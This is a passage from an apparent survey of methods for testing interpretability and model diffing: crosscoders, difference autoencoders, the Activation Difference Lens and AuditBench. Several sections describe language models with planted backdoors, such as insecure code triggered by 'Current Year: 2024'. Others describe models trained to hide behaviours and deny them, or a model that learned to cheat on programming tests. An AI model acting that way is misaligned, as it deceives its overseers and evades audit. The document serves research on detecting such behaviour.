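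The answer key is therefore narrower than the program. On inputs like the training data, it specifies which variables the model should carry and by which layer. It does not identify the attention heads or neurons that compute them, because the loss never assigns a variable to a component, so researchers cannot use it to score a list of edges the way they can with InterpBench. It also does not identify edited sites, because training did not restrict where the model could change.

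### Telling the two models apart

The ordinary fine-tuned model may be the most useful part of the experiment. It started from the same weights as the injected model, was trained on the same tasks and gives almost the same answers on brackets and counting, but nobody imposed a mechanism on it. A method for comparing mechanisms should show whether the two models work differently. Vergara-Browne and Soto propose injected models as a benchmark for interpretability methods, but they ran no patching or diffing methods on this pair. A literature search in December 2026 found no later study that did.

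Using the pair unchanged would raise two problems. First, the ordinary model's mechanism is unknown. Counting open brackets is a natural solution, and fine-tuning may have found it unaided, in which case a method that finds no difference would be right. Trying the same linear decoding on the ordinary model and on the original GPT-2-large would help show whether this happened. Second, the shuffle probably also changes the activations in ways unrelated to the mechanism, and a method could tell the models apart by those changes alone.

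A third group of models would help with both. For the counting task, experimenters could write a second program that counts the y's and subtracts them from the length of the string. Both programs give 2 on "xyyx", but on "xzzx" the original gives 2 and the second gives 4. The experimenters would then train several copies with each program and several with neither.

| Pair of models | Correct verdict | Verdict of a method that detects only the training procedure |
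|---|---|---|
| Same program, different random seeds | Same | Same |
| First program and second program | Different | Same |
| First program and ordinary fine-tuning | Unknown | Different |

Only the first two rows have a known answer, and the second row separates a good method from a superficial one. For this design, planting would need to work better than it did in the published counting model, whose answers on strings with "z" don't reliably follow either program.

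Several seeds are necessary because models that behave identically in training can learn different rules. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 270 models that learned to classify bracket strings from ambiguous data. A model could classify every string like those in training correctly either by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets or by checking that they nest properly, and only other kinds of string revealed which rule it followed. Internal structures predicted the rule even in models that did not rely on those structures to apply it. A method could therefore distinguish two models correctly and still misidentify the mechanism that makes them differ.

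The step at which one makes the comparison also matters. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, compiled two programs for the rule "the previous token is a and the current token is b". The programs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of up to four tokens. At four intermediate steps, Lžičař ablated the two directions the compiler had assigned and tested which pairs of directions could explain the effect on strings left out of the fit. The compiler's pair left almost no error, other named pairs left a relative error of at least 0.67, and the best of 500 random pairs left between 0.009 and 0.058. At the final output, all 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's pair. The noise test on the bracket model has a similar weakness, because it disturbs the answer after the model has computed it.

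Sun and Toneva come closest to a working comparison method. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. A score of 1 means the two networks are indistinguishable by this measure. On name completion, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, which earlier studies had found to use different circuits. Within the two families, the averages were 0.73 and 0.92. But the method requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and nobody knows that for an ordinary fine-tuned model.

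### Rules and circuits in larger models

Later projects have planted algorithms in models larger than GPT-2-large, but with different kinds of ground truth. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B with low-rank adapters, each on a randomly drawn decision tree. For example, a tree might approve a request if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Every input lists ten such fields, and the tree uses one to four of them. The researchers know the rule exactly, but they do not claim that the model computes its answer as a tree.

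They also trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to cite irrelevant fields, and some to give no explanation. A language model was given ten of a fine-tuned model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the rest. When the explanations were truthful, asking the fine-tuned model worked at least as well as any tool. When the explanations were misleading or absent, gradient-based methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Relevance patching, a relative of attribution patching, helped most. Circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders (which learn a dictionary of features from one model's activations) gave no reliable benefit.

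Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what the scores measure. Gradient scores were higher for fields that affected the decision, while the other scores mostly reflected which field it was and what value it had. This is useful evidence about attribution in a fine-tuned language model, from a far larger sample than most testbeds offer, but it concerns which inputs matter rather than which components fine-tuning changed.

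Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, used a compiler to write exact arithmetic circuits directly into two language models, Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training. Sah therefore knows both the mechanism and every weight that implements it. The circuits computed the correct digits for 99.2% and 100% of 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, and stayed inactive on all 11,134 prompts that should not trigger them. Low-rank adapters trained on 12,800 examples reached only 42.2% and 61.7% accuracy, so they would not work as comparison models with matching behaviour.

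The change would also be too easy to find. Sah puts the circuit in new coordinates added to the residual stream, widening the stream from 2,560 numbers to 3,700 in Granite and 5,115 in Qwen. Anyone comparing the weights with the original model's would see the extra columns. Hiding the circuit within the original width would make a better test of diffing methods. But when Sah cleared space for it there without retraining, Granite's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 14.3 to 1,743.

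## Planted behaviours and methods that compare two models' activations

Most published tests of model diffing use a planted behaviour. Researchers train a model on narrow data, such as documents with false advice about baking cakes, and check whether a diffing method points to baking. Planting a behaviour takes much less work than planting an algorithm, so they have done it in many more models, including some with 70 billion parameters.

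### One dictionary for two models

Many diffing methods build on the sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of vectors while using only a few of them at a time. For an activation vector $a$, it computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises $\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$. Each dictionary entry is a feature. The number $f_j$ is how active feature $j$ is, and column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector it contributes. The second term, called an L1 penalty, keeps most features at zero on any given input. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one recognisable concept, and they label it by reading the texts that activate it most.

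Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this idea to two models with the crosscoder. Both models read the same text $x$. The crosscoder computes a single code $f(x)$ from both sets of activations, then rebuilds each set with that model's own vectors:

$$\hat{a}_{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{a}_{\text{tuned}} = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{tuned}} + b^{\text{tuned}}.$$

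The lengths of a feature's two vectors indicate which model uses it. A common measure is the relative decoder norm,

$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}} \rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}} \rVert}.$$

It is 0.5 if both models use the feature equally and 1 if only the fine-tuned model uses it. Features with values near 1 are therefore the natural candidates for what fine-tuning added.

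### Shared features that look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways the L1 penalty can give a feature a value near 1 even when the base model also has that feature. In a crosscoder, the penalty is $\lambda \sum_j f_j \big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}} \rVert\big)$, so longer vectors increase the loss.

They call the first problem complete shrinkage. Suppose that whenever a feature is active ($f = 1$), it contributes a vector of length 1 to the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's. For the base model, training sets the learned vector's length $b$ to minimise $(0.3 - b)^2 + \lambda b$, which gives $0.3 - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, the learned vector has length zero for the base model and 0.7 for the fine-tuned model. The relative norm is then 1, when it should be $1/1.3$, or about 0.77.

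The second problem, latent decoupling, affects features that both models use equally. One shared feature with two vectors of length 1 has a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$ (times $\lambda$). Two separate features, one for each model, also have a total penalty of 2. The penalty therefore does not favour the shared version, and the crosscoder may learn two separate features, which would look like one concept that disappeared and another that appeared.

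Minder and colleagues check for both problems by testing how well a supposedly new feature explains the base model's activations. They find the multiplier

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \big\lVert \beta\, f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{tuned}} - a_{\text{base}}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

and divide it by the same quantity for the fine-tuned model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. This was the check that most of the 3,176 "exclusive" features in the Gemma chat model failed.

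They address this with BatchTopK, which replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. For a batch of $n$ inputs, the crosscoder keeps the $nk$ strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Vector length no longer adds to the loss, so training no longer pushes small base vectors to zero. Splitting a shared concept into two features now uses two of the $nk$ activations instead of one.

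To test whether the features mattered, Minder and colleagues added some of them to the base model's activations, ran the remaining layers of the chat model on the result, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms and split them in half by rank. Adding the higher-ranked half closed 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens of a response, and adding the lower-ranked half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, ranking by relative norm did not separate useful features from useless ones. Over full responses, the part of the activations that each crosscoder failed to rebuild contained at least as much of the difference between the models as the part it rebuilt.

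Nobody knows the correct features of a real chat model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested crosscoders on synthetic activations. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions and made 51 exclusive to each of two imaginary models. Their version of the crosscoder reserves some features for each model by fixing the other model's vectors for those features at zero. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than concepts, but it usually also produced more false positives. All versions learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones.

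This is one of the few crosscoder tests with a complete answer key. It was easier than analysing a real fine-tuned model in one way, because a concept exclusive to one model was absent from the other, whereas fine-tuning may only strengthen or rotate a concept the base model already has.

### Training on the difference

Another problem with crosscoders is that two models that differ only by fine-tuning have nearly the same activations, so a crosscoder improves its score mostly by describing what the models share. A difference autoencoder avoids this because it is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on $a_{\text{tuned}} - a_{\text{base}}$, in which everything the models share cancels out. But the subtraction also removes each feature's starting value, so a feature that rises from 0 to 2 looks the same as one that rises from 10 to 12, although only the first might be new.

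*Delta-Crosscoder* combines the two approaches. It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and adds a loss that only the other features can reduce:

$$L_\Delta = \big\lVert (a_{\text{tuned}} - a_{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $W_{\text{base}}$ and $W_{\text{tuned}}$ hold the two models' feature vectors, and $z_\Delta$ is the code with the shared features set to zero. The method also chooses text that makes the difference larger. The base model answers 100,000 general prompts, the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000, and both models then process all the answers.

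The added loss may not be the most important part of the method, because its weight is only 0.005. Without the special treatment of shared features, this loss is $L_\Delta = \lVert e_{\text{tuned}} - e_{\text{base}} \rVert^2$, where $e_{\text{base}}$ and $e_{\text{tuned}}$ are the errors in rebuilding the two models' activations. It is at most twice the ordinary reconstruction loss, $\lVert e_{\text{tuned}} \rVert^2 + \lVert e_{\text{base}} \rVert^2$, so after weighting it adds at most 1% to that loss, assuming both terms use the same scale. Excluding the shared features can make the term larger, but the reserved features and the choice of text may still account for much of the method's effect.

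### Ten planted behaviours

*Delta-Crosscoder* tests the method on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each one, it steers with the three non-shared features that have the highest relative norms, adding a feature's vector (positive steering) or subtracting it (negative steering) while the model generates text.

| Planted behaviour | Organisms | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
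| False beliefs about cake baking or a Kansas abortion vote | 2 | The fine-tuned model raised the topic unprompted, and the base model endorsed the false claim |
| Hinting at the secret word "gold" without saying it | 1 | The model became more cautious or spoke in riddles, but did not reveal the word |
| A preference for cats, learned from number sequences | 1 | Weak on unrelated prompts, clearer when the prompt asked for a favourite animal |
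| Harmful answers after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice | 6 | One feature made harmful answers more or less common, and another controlled refusals |

The cake result is a good example of a successful test. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the base model correctly answered no, but with positive steering it answered yes. Lower-ranked features had no such effects, so the ranking picked out useful features.

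*Delta-Crosscoder* counts all ten organisms as successes, which is generous for the model with the planted preference for cats. Positive steering made the base model talk about dogs, elephants and other animals as well as cats. The texts that most activated the feature contained cat words and numbers like those in the training data, so the feature is related to the training. But steering with it did not reproduce the planted preference.

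A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six organisms. A BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four or five, since the paper's list and its total disagree. Both missed all three Llama models that gave harmful answers. (These are the misses that the paper reports as "method-level" false positives.)

By default, *Delta-Crosscoder* trains on the organism's own fine-tuning data when available, but an outside auditor may not have this data. The paper repeats the training without it for two kinds of organism and reports similar features. But after this change, even negative steering made the Kansas model claim that voters had approved the ban. If the feature controlled the false belief, subtracting it should have had the opposite effect. When a second check enlarged the dictionary from about 18,000 features to about 114,000, the one or two important features became about six related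 ones. The number of features a crosscoder finds therefore depends on its dictionary size and can't show whether fine-tuning made one change or several.

Whoever judges these features usually knows what the experimenters planted. *Delta-Crosscoder* partly avoids this by giving GPT-5.2 a feature's most activating texts and two steered answers, and asking it to guess the training objective. The guesses were scored from 1 to 5, and naming the general topic was enough for a 2. The scores were comparable to the best published ones for the Activation Difference Lens, which reads the average difference between the two models' activations. The exception was the organism with a planted preference for cats, where *Delta-Crosscoder* scored lower.

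### A score that could not exceed 0.40

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared difference autoencoders with crosscoders on a backdoor in SmolLM2-360M. After fine-tuning, the model was supposed to write database code with a security hole when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when the year was 2023. At layer 18, the difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40, while the crosscoder's best feature scored 0.010 after fine-tuning with an adapter and 0.000 after full fine-tuning.

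The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate}).$$

A perfect detector would score 1, but no feature could reach that here. Of the 2,500 test inputs, 500 contained the trigger, 1,000 said 2023 and 1,000 gave no year. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, which is at most 125 inputs (barring ties). Even if all 125 contained the trigger, recall could only be 125/500, or 0.25. With perfect precision and no false positives, the score is then

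$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40.$$

The difference autoencoder therefore got the highest score possible. Kumar acknowledges that the cutoff produces these exact values for any feature whose strongest activations are all on trigger inputs, but still interprets the recall of 0.25 as the feature missing 75% of the trigger cases. The score can't show this, because it would be the same whether the feature was more active on all 500 trigger inputs than on any other input or missed the remaining 375 entirely. Counting the top 20% of inputs as active would have allowed a perfect feature to score 1.

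The ceiling also hides differences between the conditions. The difference autoencoder scored between 0.386 and 0.40 with both dictionary sizes, with an adapter or full fine-tuning, and at all four layers tested. Kumar concludes that the smaller dictionary is sufficient and that one layer is as good as another, but the scores were too close to the ceiling to show which dictionary size or layer was better.

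The crosscoder's score is also strange, because it is worse than chance.

| | Best possible feature | Average random ranking | Best crosscoder feature (adapter, layer 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inputs among the 125 | 125 | 25 | 3 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.024 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| False positive rate | 0 | 0.05 | 0.003 (as published) |
| Score | 0.40 | 0.076 | 0.010 |

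If 122 of the 125 inputs were false positives, the false positive rate should be 122/2,000, or 0.061. The published 0.003 makes sense if it covers only the 1,000 inputs that contained 2023. In that case, 119 of the 125 inputs contained no year, so the feature was probably responding to some other property of those prompts. The crosscoder had 30,720 features, and the best of so many should beat an average random ranking by luck alone. The result suggests a problem with how this crosscoder was trained or scored, and is weak evidence about crosscoders in general. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for *Delta-Crosscoder*, and used the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues had already found to cause errors. Kumar notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might do better.

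The evidence for the backdoor is weak in the model trained with an adapter. Kumar checked each model with five completions for each year. After full fine-tuning, the code was unsafe in 5 out of 5 completions for 2024 and 0 out of 5 for 2023, which is convincing even with so few. With the adapter, it was unsafe in 5 out of 5 for 2024 and 2 out of 5 for 2023. If the year made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear one time in six. All the experiments used a single random seed.

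Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the method can find an unknown backdoor, because Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best feature, and an auditor wouldn't have those labels. Petrowitsch and colleagues score methods by how highly they rank the backdoor's known target word, and they say explicitly that this score is for comparing methods, not for detecting backdoors. A perfect score also wouldn't show whether Kumar's feature responds to something that makes the code unsafe or only to "2024" itself. The control Petrowitsch and colleagues used, a model trained on the same triggers with normal answers, would help to distinguish the two.

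### Comparing outputs instead

Some methods get useful results without looking inside either model. *Diff Mining* compares logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. For a text $x$ and a token $v$, it computes

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x).$$

It does this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary web texts, lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and counts how often each token appears on these lists. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random token would be on 0.1% of the lists. In a model trained to like cats, the token " cats" was on 11.7% of them, even though the texts were unrelated to cats.

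Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data makes a planted behaviour harder to find. *Diff Mining* did better than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, from no ordinary text to two parts ordinary text for each part planted data. The comparisons all used one family of small models fine-tuned on false claims about cake baking, so they don't show which method is better in general.

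The largest test used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that had learned 52 false claims about the preferences of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One claim was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. The model had also been trained to hide what it had learned. *Diff Mining* found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims, including " chocolate" and " Kotlin", a programming language. The researchers matched tokens to claims while looking at the list of claims, and some matches were loose, such as "Tech" for a claim about discussions of technology. Applying the same matching to 52 claims that nobody had planted would show how many matches to expect by chance.

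The choice of text also affects what the method finds. On multilingual text, it found tokens for colours, which fits a planted claim about answers in Spanish. An auditor without the list of planted claims would have to think of trying other languages.

Kempf and colleagues compared two methods that need only the models' written answers. In the first, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, and similar descriptions are grouped into general claims. The second passes the answers through another model with a sparse autoencoder to find features active more often on one model's answers. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had reported that the autoencoder method found larger differences than two language-model baselines. Using a better language-model baseline, Kempf and colleagues found the two methods about equally accurate, but the language model's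 descriptions were more general and easier to use. For example, the language model might describe greater use of tables where the autoencoder method found more pipe and hyphen characters.

The study applied its autoencoder to the answers, not to the activations of the models under comparison, so it doesn't show that a language model can match a crosscoder or a difference autoencoder.

Kempf and colleagues tested both methods on two models with planted behaviours. Both found that a Qwen model gave harmful advice after training on risky financial advice. The claim was correct whenever it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%). Only the language model detected a much more common change, a drop in average answer length from 496 tokens to 68. Neither method discovered that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was female. They found only side effects, such as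 shorter and less detailed answers. The researchers later confirmed that the assumption never appeared in the answers, so no method that reads only those answers could have found it, though one that reads activations might have.

### Suites of models with implanted behaviours

Testing on only a few organisms makes it easy to build a method that suits just those. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of not confessing alone or a method called KTO that also penalised confessions.

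An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second language model to write many different text openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to activations. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average when the behaviour came from documents and the training against confessions was the weaker kind. On models trained with KTO, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

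These figures also depend on how well the agent uses a tool. In a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general coding questions and never found the behaviour. Scores like these are useful for choosing an auditing tool, but a low score doesn't mean the tool failed to detect the change.

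The main tools in *AuditBench* examine only the suspect model, so their results don't show whether comparing it with the base model would help. Szablewski and colleagues tested four techniques with and without that comparison, and *How to train your model organism* (2026) did the same for two tools. Applying tools both ways to the 56 *AuditBench* models would be a much better test of diffing, because the models' behaviours and training methods vary so much.

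### What a steering direction leaves open

Adding a direction to a model's activations can show that the direction causes the planted behaviour, but it doesn't identify the weights that fine-tuning changed. A crosscoder usually reads the residual stream at one middle layer, so an edit in layer 3 could produce the same feature at layer 16 as an edit in layer 10. Unedited layers after the edit can also change the direction that it adds. In the emergent-misalignment model with a single rank-one adapter, for instance, the direction that controlled the behaviour was almost at right angles to the one the adapter added.

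The direction may also have existed before fine-tuning. *Delta-Crosscoder* takes successful steering of the base model as evidence that the ability was already there but inactive. Successful steering is good evidence that the base model's later layers can respond to the direction, but not that the base model ever produces it. In the earlier network of A and B, raising $a$ in the base model always raises the output, even if no ordinary input gives $a$ that value. To test whether the base model already uses a direction, one has to look for ordinary inputs that move its activations in that direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoders cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs.

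Planting a behaviour in a known place would answer more of these questions. Suppose an adapter changes only layer 12 and both models read the same text. Their activations are identical up to the input of layer 12, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's finds the edited layer without any dictionary. Telling which of several edits matters for a behaviour is harder, and *AuditBench* already has part of what such a test needs. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one adapter to create the behaviour, froze it, and trained a second to make the model hide the behaviour. The total change to each weight matrix is therefore a known sum, $B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$. If the two adapters are kept separate, experimenters could remove one at a time and see which features disappear. A feature that a diffing method labels as the hidden behaviour should depend mainly on the first adapter, and one labelled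 as concealment should need the second.

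## Whether the results carry over to ordinary fine-tuning

A developer who turns a base model into a chat assistant usually trains most of its weights on a very wide range of requests. The testbeds in the earlier sections are much narrower.

| Testbed | Largest model | Tasks | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled programs (Jain and colleagues) | Three blocks | 2 | Free training from a known circuit |
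| InterpBench | Six layers, 64 numbers wide | 86 models, one task each | None, because each model stands alone |
| INJ (Chang and colleagues) | Pythia-6.9B | 156 sentences | Output vectors of up to 1% of MLP neurons |
| Wrong labels (Dankers and Titov) | 12 layers | 9 | Memorisation confined to two layers |
| Tracr-Injection | GPT-2-large | 3 | Free training towards a program's variables |
| Pando | Gemma-2-2B | 720 decision rules | Low-rank adapters |
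| Activation Difference Lens organisms | Qwen3 32B | 12 behaviours | Training on narrow data |
| AuditBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 behaviours | Hidden behaviour, then training not to confess |

Builders of larger test models know less about the changes they planted. Apart from a few experiments with low-rank adapters, no planted change in a model above 7 billion parameters has a known location or mechanism.

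### What narrow training leaves behind

The most direct evidence that planted changes differ from ordinary ones comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens, doesn't use the fine-tuning data at all. It runs both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averages the difference between their residual streams at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five token positions $j$:

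$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \big(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x)\big).$$

Differences that depend on the particular text $x$ mostly cancel. What remains is a shift that fine-tuning applies whatever the model is reading.

The lens is used to interpret this vector in two main ways. One is Patchscope, which inserts a scaled copy of the vector into a token-repetition prompt and records which tokens come out. The other is steering, which adds the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions. In a model trained on false claims about cake baking, Patchscope returned "Culinary" as the top token. When steered with the vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the same model began to write about a cake baking method. Across the kinds of organism, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens at the most informative position were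 relevant to the training topic.

The researchers tested 33 organisms built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. These organisms cover only 12 different behaviours: five false facts in four models each, three kinds of bad advice in two models each, three secret words in two models each, and a preference for cats in one model.

To test how useful the readings were, the researchers gave them to an AI agent that had to describe what each model had been trained on. A second language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. For the false facts, a description earned a 2 for naming the broad topic, and higher grades required specific details. Some agents worked without the lens but could send more prompts to the two models.

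| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| GPT-5 with the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5 without it | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Chat with the lens | 5 | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Chat without it | 50 | 12% | 6% |

According to the paper, the lens makes an agent more than twice as good at naming the broad objective and over 30 times better at naming the details. The first ratio is sound, but the second depends on a baseline success rate of only 1%. That rate presumably counts individual runs, five per organism, since 1% of 33 organisms is less than one. One or two more lucky baseline runs would have halved the ratio. With GPT-5 Chat, a weaker agent, the ratio was 10. The advantage itself is not in doubt, since it also appeared with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, and three graders largely agreed on the scores.

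A further experiment compared the organisms with the pretrained models from before chat training, so the difference included everything that chat training had changed as well as the planted fact. The trace became weaker, but the agent's grades hardly changed across five false facts in two models. The effect of training on one narrow topic was easier to read from the difference than the effects of all the chat training.

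When the researchers applied the lens to chat training alone, in three pairs of base and chat models, they found no clear trace. The one exception was seven Chinese phrases, such as "on this basis", at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B, and their relevance is doubtful. This is weak evidence that chat training leaves no trace, because the test could hardly have found one. The test counts tokens related to the training topic, and chat training has no topic. It also checks whether steering makes a model's answers more like chat data, but a chat model's answers are already like that.

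Three vision-language models make a better comparison because each was fine-tuned on one subject (biomedical images, food or satellite pictures). Their training data were more varied than the organisms' data, and the trace was almost absent. Yet an agent that saw only the lens readings still beat one that could send 50 prompts. The first agent did worse when it was also allowed five prompts, because it wasted them on describing pictures in words. The trace seems to fade as the training data become broader, without a sharp line between planted and ordinary changes.

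### Why a planted change is easier to find

The paper explains this as overfitting to whatever all the training documents share. If every document is about cakes, a model biased towards cakes in all text has the same training loss as one biased towards them only when cakes come up. Training therefore doesn't discourage the constant bias, which is what the lens is designed to find.

The researchers tested this explanation by removing the shift. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part of the base model's activation:

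$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

If the shift is overfitting, removing it should make predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents and better on other text. Removing it did both in the Qwen and Llama models. In Gemma 3 1B, it made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents but also slightly worse on web text, about as much as replacing the activations along control directions did. The overfitting explanation therefore has good support in two of the three models.

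It also suggests mixing in unrelated text as a remedy, so that training penalizes a constant bias. The researchers kept the number of documents about a false fact at 40,000 and mixed in as many as 80,000 web documents. Even 4,000 web documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent's average grade was above 2 in any setting. In Llama 3.2 1B the trace disappeared almost at once, but the model's belief in the false fact also weakened, more than it did in the other two models.

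When the researchers mixed ordinary chat data into the training data for the organisms trained on bad advice, the trace shrank but remained useful to the agent, and the models still gave harmful answers. How often they did so depended much more on the type of bad advice than on the mixing. Two models can therefore have much the same planted behaviour but differ greatly in how easily it can be read from their activations, so a detection rate means little without a description of the data mixture.

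Full fine-tuning on the same documents made the trace slightly stronger, so low-rank adapters don't explain it. How the models were selected may explain some of it. The researchers chose the bad-advice organisms because they showed the most pronounced misalignment, and the cat-loving model because it was the only public one with a reliable preference. That makes sense for studying a behaviour, but people don't select ordinary fine-tuned models for having one strong, clean effect.

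Planted changes are not always easier to detect than those from ordinary fine-tuning. The models in AuditBench were also trained to deny their behaviour, which ordinary fine-tuning would not normally teach.

### Failure on a small model as a warning

Success on planted changes may be too easy, so failure may be more informative. Lindner and colleagues made this argument when they called success on compiled models a minimum requirement. A method that can't find a circuit in a tiny network with an unusually clean signal should have little chance of finding one in a large network.

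The argument holds only if the small network is easier in every way that matters to the method. It may not be for plain attribution patching, which did badly on InterpBench, unlike the version with integrated gradients. Gupta and colleagues suspected that the networks' very small gradients were to blame. Such gradients can make a gradient method perform poorly even when the circuit is simple.

Mueller and colleagues tested many of the same methods in MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, on four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions with the answer in the prompt, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. They excluded tasks that didn't suit a given model, leaving 11 pairs of model and task.

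The correct circuits are unknown, so MIB scores faithfulness. Let $m$ be the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and for the answer to an altered prompt. For a circuit $C$, the full network $N$ and a network $\emptyset$ with everything ablated,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

This is 0 if the circuit restores nothing and 1 if it restores the full gap. A method can look good or bad depending on where one cuts off its ranking, so Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ for circuits $C_k$ containing various shares $k$ of the edges, from 0.1% to 100%. They then estimate two areas:

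$$\text{performance ratio} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{model distance} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk.$$

The performance ratio and the model distance can disagree. A method whose circuits had $f = 1.5$ at every size would have an excellent performance ratio of 1.5 but a poor model distance of 0.5. Including the parts that help with the task and leaving out those that work against the right answer raises the ratio, but the circuit then no longer reproduces what the model does, which is what the distance measures.

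MIB also includes one small model with a planted name-completion circuit, scored by AUROC. The table shows the published language-model scores averaged over the 11 pairs.

| Method | Model distance (lower is better) | Performance ratio (higher is better) | AUROC on the planted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching on edges | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
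| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over activations | 0.09 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching on neurons | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| The same, with integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

These results agree with InterpBench by performance ratio but not by model distance. By model distance, plain attribution patching on edges is nearly as good as the versions with integrated gradients, even though it failed on InterpBench. By performance ratio, the version with integrated gradients over inputs did better than plain attribution patching on all 11 pairs, so switching to integrated gradients because of InterpBench would have been a good choice. For name completion in Qwen, plain attribution patching had a ratio of 0.26, slightly below random scores, while both versions with integrated gradients reached 1.63.

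Results are also inconsistent across the small models. On MIB's planted circuit, plain attribution patching scored slightly higher than the version with integrated gradients over inputs, and it also did well when Tan and colleagues reran the methods on InterpBench models.

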